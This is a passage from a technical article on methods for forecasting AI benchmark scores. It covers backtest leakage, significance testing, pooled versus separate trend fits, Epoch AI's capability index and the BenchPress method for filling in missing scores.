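Capability measures are one source of leakage. A Chatbot Arena rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, so a rating downloaded today for a 2023 model partly reflects votes involving its successors. Latent capability estimates have the same problem, because new scores change the estimates for old models and benchmarks. Forecasters can avoid this by using archived ratings and re-estimating latent capabilities at every cutoff. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* re-estimated at every cutoff the general capability measure it derived from benchmark scores, and left out the benchmark it was predicting. It reports no similar precaution for its Arena ratings.

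A strict backtest needs the date on which each score became public. If somebody runs model A on benchmark Z three years after A's release, a table sorted by release date places the score three years too early, before benchmark Z existed.

Pooled methods are also open to leakage between benchmarks. Suppose a researcher hides the last record of each benchmark in the invented table instead of using a common cutoff date. Model D's score on X is hidden, but its scores on Y and Z remain in the data. A pooled method can use those scores to estimate how good D is, and a separate method can't, so the test is biased towards pooling. Hewamalage and colleagues warn about this leakage for all models fitted across series whose dates don't line up.

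The choice of benchmarks can also depend on later events. Researchers tend to pick benchmarks that are still in use and have plenty of scores. A benchmark probably has few scores if models went from 10% to 95% on it within months, or if no model made progress. The benchmarks they pick are likely to have more similar slopes than benchmarks in general, which would make pooling look better than it is for a newly published benchmark.

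A backtest can also use hindsight about a benchmark's ceiling. Suppose a benchmark has records of 60%, 75% and 85% at half-year intervals. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100% predicts 96% one year after the last record. If researchers learn from later models that faulty answer keys limit scores to 90%, a curve with that ceiling predicts 89%. A researcher who uses the lower ceiling in the backtest removes most of the error that a forecaster at the time would have made.

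Researchers running a backtest usually know roughly what happened, and can keep adjusting a method until it fits. In *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021), Makridakis, Fry and colleagues recommend fixing hypotheses before a competition starts, so that nobody invents an explanation after seeing the results. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), the econometrician Francis Diebold argues that holding out part of the past data doesn't necessarily protect well against overfitting. He considers such tests most useful for comparing how methods performed in particular historical episodes.

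### How much independent evidence there is

A backtest can produce hundreds of forecast errors but little independent evidence, because frontier releases are few and errors are correlated across benchmarks. After one unexpectedly good release, the method with steeper slopes will probably be more accurate on most benchmarks.

If the differences between two methods' errors have a correlation of ρ between any two of *m* benchmarks, their average is as informative as

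$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent differences. For ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. No number of additional benchmarks would raise it above 2.

Moving the cutoff in small steps also makes the test seem to contain more independent evidence than it does. A three-year test period has room for nine one-year forecasts made at quarterly intervals, but only three of them can cover separate years. Because the forecasts overlap, a single surprising release would affect several neighbouring ones.

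### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed what became the standard test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate. For each forecast, let $d_i$ be the first method's loss minus the second's, where the loss may be the squared error, the absolute error or another penalty. The null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero. For forecasts *h* steps ahead, the statistic is

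$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left[\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right]/n}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\hat\gamma_k$ is their covariance with the differences *k* steps earlier. The covariances allow for overlapping forecasts. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a comparison of methods on Canadian economic data, also applies the usual correction for small samples. This multiplies the statistic by

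$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with a *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom.

With errors measured in percentage points, the squared-error differences between P and S are 96 and −35 for the two forecasts. The corrected statistic is 0.47, but with two observations it would have to exceed 12.7 to be significant at the 5% level. The average difference has the opposite sign in logits, so the test doesn't show which scale to use.

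With only eight forecasts, the average difference has to be about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the individual differences to reach significance, even for forecasts one step ahead. The corrections for overlap also assume regular time steps, but models are released at irregular intervals.

Even larger samples can fail to show which method is more accurate. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two groups of neural networks with persistence on 966 trading days of the S&P 500 stock index. Persistence had slightly lower errors, but the differences weren't significant. The paper attributes this to a lack of statistical power and doesn't treat the methods as equally good. Daily share prices are an extreme case because persistence is very hard to beat there. Differences between benchmark forecasts may be larger and easier to detect, but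 a non-significant result from a dozen releases would still be no evidence that two methods are equally accurate.

*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) shows that the test loses power as the loss differences become more strongly correlated over time, which can happen in comparisons with a naive forecast. On a steadily rising benchmark, a persistence forecast, which repeats the last score, is too low every time, so its errors are likely to be correlated in this way. The test may then fail to detect that even this simple forecast is less accurate than the alternative.

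Researchers who try many methods risk false positives. Epoch AI, for instance, has compared eight curves. If eight methods were all exactly as accurate as a baseline and the tests were independent, there would be a 34% chance that at least one would appear significantly different at the 5% level. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes tests by White and Hansen that account for this risk by considering all the methods together.

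### How the level of aggregation changes the winner

Researchers also have to decide whether to score forecasts of a total or of its parts. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, measured how much this choice matters using data from their employer, an online marketplace for technicians. They forecast the monthly value of completed work for 1,887 business customers over 67 months. The company's own method takes the value from the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent momentum.

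The company's method ranked 2nd of 19 on the market total, where no other method was significantly better, but 23rd of 25 on individual customers, where 19 methods were significantly better. The two comparisons differed in their cutoffs, methods and error measures, so the researchers repeated them with the same 19 methods and eight cutoffs. The company's method again ranked 2nd on the total, and it ranked 17th on individual customers. Weighting customers in proportion to their spending didn't restore its position.

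The researchers tested cases between these extremes by sorting the platform's 5,779 customers into groups and forecasting each group's total. The table shows the company method's rank among 19 methods by weighted absolute percentage error, which is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of actual values.

| Number of groups | Customers grouped by size | Customers grouped at random |
|---|---|---|
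| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 14 | 6 |
| 25 | 14 | 10 |
| 125 | 16 | 15 |
| 625 | 16 | 16 |

This happens because individual ups and downs cancel in a total. In a typical month, the market total moved by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's value moved by 32%. Many methods can forecast the smooth total, but they differ more on irregular individual series. Islam and Mohammed found the same reversal in Walmart's public sales data, where a similar baseline ranked first of seven methods on total sales and last on individual products in individual stores. On Australian tourism data, whose individual series are smooth, the baseline still fell from first to last, but only one of the six other methods was significantly better.

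Some of the study's methods were fitted across all customers, with mixed results. Two neural networks fitted this way ranked first and second on individual customers, while three tree-based models ranked 16th to 18th, behind a simple three-month moving average, which ranked 7th. The study doesn't compare pooled regression with separate trends, and it contains no AI benchmarks.

The significance test also used many more errors per method for individual customers (66,068) than for the total (126), enough to make even small differences significant. Because customers share the same months, Islam and Mohammed also averaged the differences across customers within each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 better methods remained significantly better. Benchmark researchers could similarly average across benchmarks for each model release, so that one unusual model doesn't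 count as dozens of observations.

Which method has the lower error can also depend on whether researchers average over scores or over benchmarks. Suppose a backtest contains ten scores on an old benchmark and one score on each of two new ones. Separate trends miss by an average of 3 points on the old benchmark and 12 on each new one, while pooled regression misses by 5 and 8. Separate trends have the lower average error over the twelve scores (4.5 points against 5.5), but pooled regression has the lower average over the three benchmarks (7 points against 9).

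## Backtests on later models' benchmark scores

Very few studies have backtested forecasts of AI benchmark scores. Of these, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing separate trends with pooling. It tests six ways of predicting later models' scores.

### Six routes from date or compute to a score

The data are the scores of 38 models, released between early 2023 and September 2024, on the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly downloadable models. The benchmarks are IFEval (following instructions), BBH (mixed reasoning tasks), MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about stories) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

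Each forecasting method starts from a model's release date or its training compute. Developers often train small models on more data than is efficient for training, because small models are cheaper to run. The researchers therefore replaced each model's training compute with the smallest amount that would have reached the same predicted training loss.

The direct route fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark by itself. If *x* is the date or the logarithm of compute, then

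$$\text{score} = \sigma(ax+b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

This is a straight line in logits, like the separate fit in the first section. It uses only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model outscored or, when *x* is compute, those that no model with less compute outscored. When *x* is the date, the direct route is per-benchmark extrapolation.

The other routes have two steps, with a general capability measure *z* in between:

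$$z = cx + d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(ez+f)$$

The researchers used either the Chatbot Arena rating (Elo) or PC-1, the first principal component of the benchmark scores, as *z*. PC-1 is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. For each benchmark, they computed PC-1 from the scores on the other five.

They fitted the first equation to frontier models only, because they wanted to forecast the frontier. They fitted the second to all the models available at the cutoff, because they expected frontier models to have the same relation between capability and score as other models. This gave them many more data points for the second equation. Their expectation would be wrong if, for example, developers of small models trained them specifically to do well on these tests.

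The forecast is still an S-shaped curve in *x*. As in the first section, its slope is the product of a benchmark-specific number (here *e*) and the growth of general capability (here *c*). With Elo, all six benchmarks share the same *c*. With PC-1, *c* varies a little between benchmarks because each has its own version of the measure.

### The errors

The researchers split the models by release date into four groups of nine or ten. They used an expanding window, predicting each group after the first from all earlier groups. The table gives the average RMSE on frontier models, where 0.1 is 10 percentage points.

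| Intermediate measure | From release date | From compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct) | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

With date as the input, the PC-1 route's error was 34% lower than the direct route's, and the Elo route's was 24% lower. With compute as the input, the PC-1 route's error was only 12% lower and the Elo route's was two thirds higher, so an intermediate measure doesn't always help. Errors are less comparable between the two columns than within one, because the date and compute frontiers can contain different models.

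When Pimpale and colleagues instead predicted scores from each measure's known value, the RMSE over all models was 0.068 for PC-1, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date. Release date did badly in this test because many new models are small, but it did better than compute in two-step forecasts of the frontier. Some of the error in the all-model results probably comes from faulty data. Qwen2.5 72B, which has the highest Elo in the sample, scores 1% on MATH Level 5, while its predecessor scores 38%.

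For their January 2026 forecasts, the researchers predicted Elo from date and then benchmark scores from Elo, although using PC-1 instead had done better. Most frontier models have an Arena rating, but many lack the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires.

### How far the result supports pooling

The direct date route extends each benchmark's own trend, while the PC-1 route uses scores from five other benchmarks, so the drop from 0.125 to 0.082 is evidence for pooling. But the PC-1 route also includes models that set no records, which the direct route discards. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the drop comes from sharing a growth rate and how much comes from having more data for each curve. It also doesn't include a panel regression with a common slope, ARIMA or exponential smoothing. The Elo route doesn't pool benchmarks, since its extra information comes from people's votes.

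The test conditions also favoured pooling. The ten oldest models had set only three to five clear records on each benchmark, based on the scores in the paper's appendix. A separate slope fitted to so few points is very noisy (see the formulas in the second section). The result might be different for a benchmark with fifteen records.

There are also few records to test the forecasts on. Ignoring ties, the later models set 16 records across the six benchmarks, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B together set half of them. No model in the sample beat the MuSR score of a model from January 2024. The paper reports no significance test and describes its frontier errors as likely to be noisy.

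The paper doesn't report a persistence forecast either. A rough calculation from the appendix gives persistence an RMSE between 0.06 and 0.11 on these records, depending on the group boundaries and the method of averaging errors. The direct date route (RMSE 0.125) probably did worse than persistence, and the PC-1 route (0.082) may or may not have done better. This is a poor result for both routes, because persistence forecasts are always too low for record-setting models.

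The possible leakage through Arena ratings, described in the last section, could make the 0.095 look better than it should, but it doesn't affect the PC-1 result.

The test ends just as AI progress changed, which is a more serious problem than its two-month windows. The sample contains no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the frontier of its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The backtest therefore provides no evidence about how accurate either kind of forecast is when the trend speeds up, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that their forecasts may be too low for this reason.

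### An earlier test on record improvements

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) compared partially pooled forecasts with separate ones, but mostly on speedruns, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. They used 25 speedrun categories with at least 50 records each on a public website, so their data series were far longer than any AI benchmark's.

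They predicted the size of the next improvement from the number of records so far. If $R_{c,t}$ is the *t*-th record time in category *c*, the model is

$$\ln \ln \frac{R_{c,t}}{R_{c,t+1}} = \alpha_c + \beta_c \ln t + \varepsilon_{c,t}$$

When $\beta_c$ is negative, improvements shrink as records accumulate, following a power law. The random-effects version partially pools the categories by drawing each one's $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_c$ from a shared normal distribution. The researchers fitted this version to the first ten records in each category and predicted the 1,481 improvements that followed.

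They compared the pooled model with the same equation fitted to each category separately. The paper calls this "fixed effects", a term that Pesaran and colleagues use for a shared slope. They also compared it with a forecast of no change and an exponential moving average of past improvements. The separate fits and the moving average had an advantage because they could use every record up to the one being forecast, while the pooled model used only the first ten. The moving average also used the decay rate that worked best in hindsight.

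The pooled model had an average L2 error, a measure based on squared errors, of 3.20%. This was significantly lower than the 3.33% for predicting no change (*p* < 0.00001), but not significantly lower than the 3.32% for the moving average (*p* = 0.15). The separate fits had an error of 3.22%, and the paper gives no significance level for the difference between them and the pooled model. The gap in absolute error was slightly wider, with 0.59% for the pooled model and 0.62% for the separate fits.

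Erdil and Sevilla then varied the number of early records that the pooled model could use. Each row of the table covers a different set of later improvements, so the errors are comparable only within a row.

| Early records per category | No change | Partially pooled | Separate | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.546% | 3.285% | 3.538% | 3.790% |
| 5 | 3.314% | 3.163% | 3.173% | 3.447% |
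| 10 | 3.332% | 3.203% | 3.221% | 3.319% |
| 20 | 1.346% | 1.224% | 1.225% | 1.268% |
| 30 | 1.357% | 1.272% | 1.252% | 1.281% |

With three records, the pooled model's error was 7% lower than that of the separate fits. By twenty records the difference had disappeared, and with thirty the separate fits were slightly better, as expected from the bias-variance argument. This is the clearest published comparison of partially pooled and separate forecasts on series of records, although it used speedruns rather than AI benchmarks.

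These forecasts predict the size of the next improvement but not its date. To predict the record eight weeks ahead, the researchers also simulated the waiting times between records. The error was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for a forecast of no change (*p* < 0.000001). They used the separate power-law fits for this test, so it is not evidence for pooling.

### The same method on machine-learning benchmarks

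Erdil and Sevilla next applied the approach to benchmark results published up to November 2021, many for tasks such as image classification and face detection. They replaced the ratio of record times with the difference between the logits of successive error rates. They hid the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and fitted the model to the remaining improvements, which averaged 3.8 per benchmark.

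Forcing the levels to be equal across benchmarks made the forecasts worse, so the researchers kept them partially pooled. Letting the slopes differ did not improve the forecasts, so they used one slope for all benchmarks. This is some support for a shared slope, but with fewer than four improvements per benchmark, moderate differences in slope would have been very hard to detect.

The common slope was −0.57, so the fifth improvement on a benchmark is typically about 40% as large as the first. A typical first improvement is 0.21 logits, which would reduce a 20% error rate to about 17%.

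| Forecast of the last improvement | L2 error | L1 error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.04% | 16.90% |
| Pooled, exponential decay | 17.30% | 10.80% |
| Pooled, power-law decay | 16.93% | 10.61% |

The power-law model's L2 error was 30% lower than that of the no-change forecast (*p* < 0.00001). That is a low bar, because every test case was an improvement, so the no-change forecast was always wrong. The test also had no common cutoff date, which allows the leakage between benchmarks described in the last section. Individual forecasts were very uncertain, with the 95% range for the size of an improvement spanning a factor of about 50.

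The paper has no separate fits or moving averages for the machine-learning data, so it can't show whether pooling caused the lower error. Any sensible forecast of improvement might have beaten a forecast of no change.

### Pooling thousands of models within a benchmark

In their February 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues tested a different kind of pooling, across models but not across benchmarks. For each of the same six benchmarks, they fit one curve of score against training compute to a large number of models from many developers.

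The curve follows the 98% level mentioned in the first section. If *z* is the base-10 logarithm of compute, it has the form

$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a+\beta z)$$

where $y_0$ is the floor and $y_0 + L$ the ceiling, so the data can place the ceiling below 100%. The researchers fitted the curve by minimising a smoothed version of the pinball loss. If a score lies above the curve, the loss is 0.98 times the gap, and if it lies below, the loss is 0.02 times the gap. An underestimate therefore costs 49 times as much as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the curve up until about 98% of the scores lie below it.

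The backtests split the models into four periods, one up to June 2024 and one for each of the next three quarters. Each test fits the curve to one period and checks it against the next. The table averages the results over the three tests and the six benchmarks. Coverage error is the difference between 98% and the share of scores at or below the curve.

| Curve | Loss, same period | Loss, next period | Coverage error, next period |
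|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00535 | 0.00623 | 3.6% |
| Separate level for each compute range | 0.00401 | 0.00500 | 2.8% |
| Flexible rising curve | 0.00400 | 0.00492 | 2.4% |
| S-shaped curve | 0.00408 | 0.00493 | 2.2% |

The constant does not depend on compute and carries the previous period's 98% level forward, so it resembles a persistence forecast. On later models, the S-shaped curve had a 21% lower loss than the constant. More flexible curves did almost no better than the S-shaped curve.

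On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the coverage error stayed within 2 percentage points. This result is weaker than it sounds. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so even a curve that is far too high has a coverage error of only 2 points. If the curve is too low, an error of 2 points means that twice as many models as intended beat it. The pinball loss penalises a curve that is too high, but only lightly.

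The main exception was the mathematics benchmark MATH Level 5, where too many newer models scored above the curve from the previous period, especially in the earliest test. IFEval had a milder version of the same problem. The researchers then evaluated another 2,400 models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. On most benchmarks, the best new scores were still below the old curves. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where the gains came mostly from models with a lot of training compute.

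Tests one quarter ahead can also miss slow drift. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues related scores to a model's parameter count and release date. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the estimated 98% level on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks with a stable compute curve, it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of that rise may come from newer models of the same size using more training data, and therefore more compute. Even so, a forecaster could not have assumed that the attainable score for a given size was fixed.

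The study is also limited as a guide to frontier forecasts, because Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only within the range of compute that both periods covered, and the next record-setting model may well use more compute than any before it. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the test on current frontier models. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited 62 selected AI systems and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed system from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had an estimate. Costa warns against treating the gaps as random, because they depend on which developers disclose information and when.

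### No direct test against standard time-series methods

No published study appears to have compared pooled regression with methods such as ARIMA or exponential smoothing, fitted to each benchmark separately, on later AI models' scores. The closest comparison using benchmark scores is by Pimpale and colleagues, and the only method it fits to each benchmark separately is an S-shaped curve.

Thomas and colleagues applied the standard methods to benchmark scores: ARIMA, two forms of exponential smoothing, linear extrapolation and Chronos-2, a neural network pretrained on many other time series. For monthly forecasts, all of these had lower errors than persistence, which repeats the last observed value. Persistence in turn had an error about a fifth lower than the historical average. But the study covers fixed models, so its series contain no progress from new releases. It also required at least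 12 months or 5 years of unbroken history, which a frontier series with irregular release dates doesn't provide. The study didn't compare these methods with a regression across benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend in their estimates of models' latent capability from October 2024, a cutoff they chose because reasoning models were just starting to appear. They expressed the forecast in units of capability, so it doesn't show how large the error would be on any individual benchmark.

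Outside AI, the marketplace study by Islam and Mohammed compares pooled models with exponential smoothing fitted to each customer's series. Exponential smoothing had an average scaled error of 0.879, higher than the two pooled neural networks (0.806 and 0.809) but lower than two pooled tree-based models (about 0.90).

The shortage of data is probably the main reason nobody has done this for AI benchmarks. Erdil and Sevilla say the shortage made it hard to build even a good moving-average comparison for machine learning, where their longest series had 14 records. At the first cutoff in Pimpale and colleagues' sample, a researcher would have had to choose and estimate an ARIMA model from three to five records.

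## Predicting missing scores from a shared capability scale

A shortage of records matters less if a forecaster can also learn from models that set none. One way to do this is to put all models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that a model's scores on some benchmarks predict its scores on the others. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does this with an equation that Ho and colleagues proposed:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

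Here σ is the S-shaped function from the last section, $C_m$ is the capability of model *m*, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark *b* in the same units. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how fast scores on benchmark *b* rise with capability. It is high if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard and low if they range from easy to very hard.

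In logits, this equation is a straight line for each benchmark, with capability in place of the date. Each benchmark has its own slope and level, but all benchmarks share the same list of model capabilities. The equation doesn't include dates or compute, so any trend in capability over time comes from the scores.

To fit the equation, Ho and colleagues started with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1, then used an algorithm to adjust them to minimise the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted scores. The differences are in percentages, so scores of exactly 0% cause no problems. They also added L2 regularisation, a penalty on large squared parameter values. Without a penalty like this, a model with perfect scores on every benchmark would have no finite capability estimate.

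The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions the same, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore anchored the scale to WinoGrande, a commonsense-reasoning test, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. One unit of capability is then one logit on WinoGrande. GPT-5 has an estimated capability of 2.65 at its high reasoning setting, which implies a WinoGrande score of 93%, and the original GPT-4 has 1.60, which implies 83%. Anchoring the scale to a different benchmark changed the results very little.

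### How well the equation fits

The equation has 253 parameters to estimate, one for each of the 179 models and two for each of the 38 benchmarks, less the two that the anchor fixes. The 1,324 scores provide about five per parameter. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to link the benchmarks.

They measured the fit by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the benchmark's average score. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures don't measure accuracy on future models, because the scores being predicted had already been used to estimate the equation's parameters, including each model's capability.

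Ten-fold cross-validation is a stricter test, which fits the equation ten times and leaves out a different tenth of the data each time. The mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did about as well, with 0.0095. However, cross-validation tests how well the equation fills gaps in the table, which is easier than forecasting. The choice of shape also matters for forecasting, because the straight line reaches 100% at a definite capability, while the S-shaped curve only approaches it.

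### From capability to a forecast

To turn the scale into a forecasting method, a forecaster needs a prediction of future capability. Ho and colleagues estimated that the capability of the best available model rises by 0.55 units a year. Take an invented benchmark with a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 2.9. A frontier model with GPT-5's capability of 2.65 would score

$$\sigma\big(4\,(2.65-2.9)\big) = \sigma(-1) = 27\%$$

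A year later, the frontier would be at 3.20 and the predicted score would be

$$\sigma\big(4\,(3.20-2.9)\big) = \sigma(1.2) = 77\%$$

The 95% confidence interval for the growth rate is 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, which gives a range of 69% to 84% for the second score. This range doesn't account for error in the benchmark's slope and difficulty, or for any change in the trend. The main analysis uses data from 2023 onward, and including the sparse earlier scores lowers the growth rate to 0.42 and the forecast to 66%.

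The growth rate depends less on which benchmarks are in the table. Ho and colleagues refitted the equation 100 times, each time dropping a random selection of benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This stability is the main reason to pool here, since forecasts for a new benchmark can use a growth rate estimated from dozens of others.

But the benchmark still needs its own $\alpha_b$. In the example, the logit score rises by 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 a year, so an error in either factor causes an error in the forecast. The table gives the standard error of the benchmark's yearly rise, assuming that scores depart from the fitted line by 0.3 logits, as in the second section, and that all errors are independent.

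| Method and data | Standard error, logits per year |
|---|---|
| Separate line through five records over one year | 0.38 |
| Shared scale, with scores from 30 models of varied capability | 0.25 |
| Shared scale, with scores from the same five record-setting models only | 0.44 |

The second row assumes that the 30 capabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 units. With only the five record-setters, the shared scale is less precise than a separate line, because the uncertainty in the growth rate adds to the uncertainty in $\alpha_b$. So in this calculation, the gain comes entirely from models that set no records. The comparison somewhat understates the shared scale's precision, though. An unusually good model has a high estimated capability as well as high scores, so scores should lie closer to a line based on capability than to one based on dates.

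### Benchmarks that are still too hard

Developers often make new benchmarks so difficult that nearly all current models score close to zero. The shared scale then helps little, because very different values of $\alpha_b$ and $D_b$ fit the data about equally well. A model with GPT-5's capability would score 2% on each of the three invented benchmarks below.

| Slope | Difficulty | Score at capability 2.30 | Score at 2.65 | Score at 3.20, a year later |
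|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.60 | 1.0% | 2% | 6% |
| 4 | 3.62 | 0.5% | 2% | 16% |
| 8 | 3.14 | 0.1% | 2% | 62% |

A weaker model, at 2.30, would score between 0.1% and 1.0%. On a test with 100 questions, the curves differ by less than one question, so the model's score can't show which curve is right. Yet the forecasts for the following year range from 6% to 62%.

Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high for this reason, which would make the forecasts for those benchmarks too low. Extrapolating a separate trend is no better, because it has to extend the same few near-zero scores. Partial pooling of the slopes would help. If most older benchmarks had slopes between 3 and 5, a forecaster could give less weight to the curves with slopes of 2 and 8. The regularisation in the published equation limits the size of the parameters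 but doesn't draw a new benchmark's slope towards the average of the others.

### Specialised models

The equation also fails when a model is much better at some kinds of task than at others. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the equation predicted from its general capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on tasks that mix text and images.

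The next record therefore depends partly on which company sets it. Suppose one company's models beat the predicted logit by 0.5 on the invented benchmark and another's fall short by 0.5. At a capability of 3.20, the first company's model would score 85% and the second company's 67%. If the same company has always held the record, a separate trend already reflects its strength on that benchmark, but the shared curve does so only if the forecaster shifts it to pass through the latest record.

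Companies might also tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. To check, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities once from benchmarks on which a major developer had reported a score and once from the rest. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress. Splitting the benchmarks at random often produced differences that large, so the test neither establishes nor rules out such tuning.

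### How many dimensions the scores have

If one number per model isn't enough, a forecaster can use more. Principal component analysis, the source of PC-1 in the last section, is a standard way to find out how many are needed. Each component after the first captures as much as possible of the variation that the earlier ones leave over.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 openly available base models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, with less than 1% of the scores missing. The first principal component of these scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the scores, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected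 programming.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos reached a similar conclusion about newer models. Most of their 84 × 133 table is empty, so they looked for smaller tables within it that have no gaps.

| Benchmarks | Models | Variation captured by one component | By two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

The small number of models partly explains these high percentages. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent directions, so two components will capture much of the variation in almost any such table.

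Their other test is more convincing. They hid some known scores, predicted them with different numbers of dimensions, and found the lowest error with two. More dimensions made the predictions worse, presumably because they fitted noise. They also removed the 17 newest models from the data and predicted each one from older models and two thirds of its own scores. Two dimensions were again best in logits, but one, two and three were about equally good in percentages.

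The main dimension is again general capability, and all 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction. The other dimension separates long-context and coding tests from competition mathematics and web-search tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is above GPT-5.5 on this dimension, so it doesn't rank models by strength. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data as theirs in which the second component was "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

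A Bayesian version of the Capabilities Index from August 2026 gives each model four ability ratings, for abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, long tasks with tools, and older question-answering tests. It also includes human test-takers, and because some tests are easy for them but hard for models, a single scale cannot rank humans and models together correctly. This version predicts left-out scores much better than a one-dimensional version.

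Fitting the extra dimensions takes a lot of data, however, and only about 6% of the cells in that table are filled, with about six scores per test-taker on average. Repeated runs of the fit agreed on one set of abilities only with two added assumptions: that some groups of people are at least as good as others at everything, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. The second assumption already builds in some progress, so a trend in the resulting abilities is not entirely independent evidence of progress. No current frontier model has scores on the tests that best define the question-answering ability, so the data don't support forecasts of that ability.

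### BenchPress

Researchers were filling in missing scores before the current index existed. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu, Ren and Jia, 2023) studied results on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos summarise the finding as more than 95% predictability. That figure concerns results within an existing collection, where similar models and tasks are available for comparison.

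BenchPress is Zeng and Papailiopoulos's own method. It converts percentage scores to logits and rescales each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If *x* is the rescaled score, the prediction is

$$\hat x_{mb} = \bar x_m + \bar x_b - \bar x + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

The first three terms combine the averages for the model, the benchmark and the whole table. The last two terms are the two dimensions, which use two numbers *u* for each model and two numbers *v* for each benchmark. The algorithm holds the *v* values fixed while it finds the best *u* values, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps many times. A penalty keeps the numbers small, and the final prediction is the average of the predictions from ten random starting points.

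In the main test, the researchers hid half of each model's scores. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 10.0 for predicting each benchmark's average. The researchers chose the median because a few very large misses would dominate a mean, so the figure is not comparable with the 10-point root mean squared error of Ho and colleagues' equation. On an August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

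The result also holds on data that other groups collected. On scores from HELM, a public leaderboard, the median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 when each benchmark's median score was used as the prediction. On a larger public collection called Every Eval Ever, the corresponding errors were 2.9 and 7.0 points.

For comparison, the researchers also gave GPT-5.5 the scores of the five most similar models and asked it for the missing score. Its median error was 4.7 points when the model and benchmark names were hidden and 3.5 when they were shown. The improvement may come from general knowledge about the models, but GPT-5.5 may also have remembered some of the published scores, which is a risk in any backtest that uses a language model as the forecaster.

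### A test on models from a later period

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested BenchPress chronologically. Before looking at any errors, they chose 27 models released between the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed a few randomly chosen scores for the new model, and predicted the rest.

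| Scores revealed | Median error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

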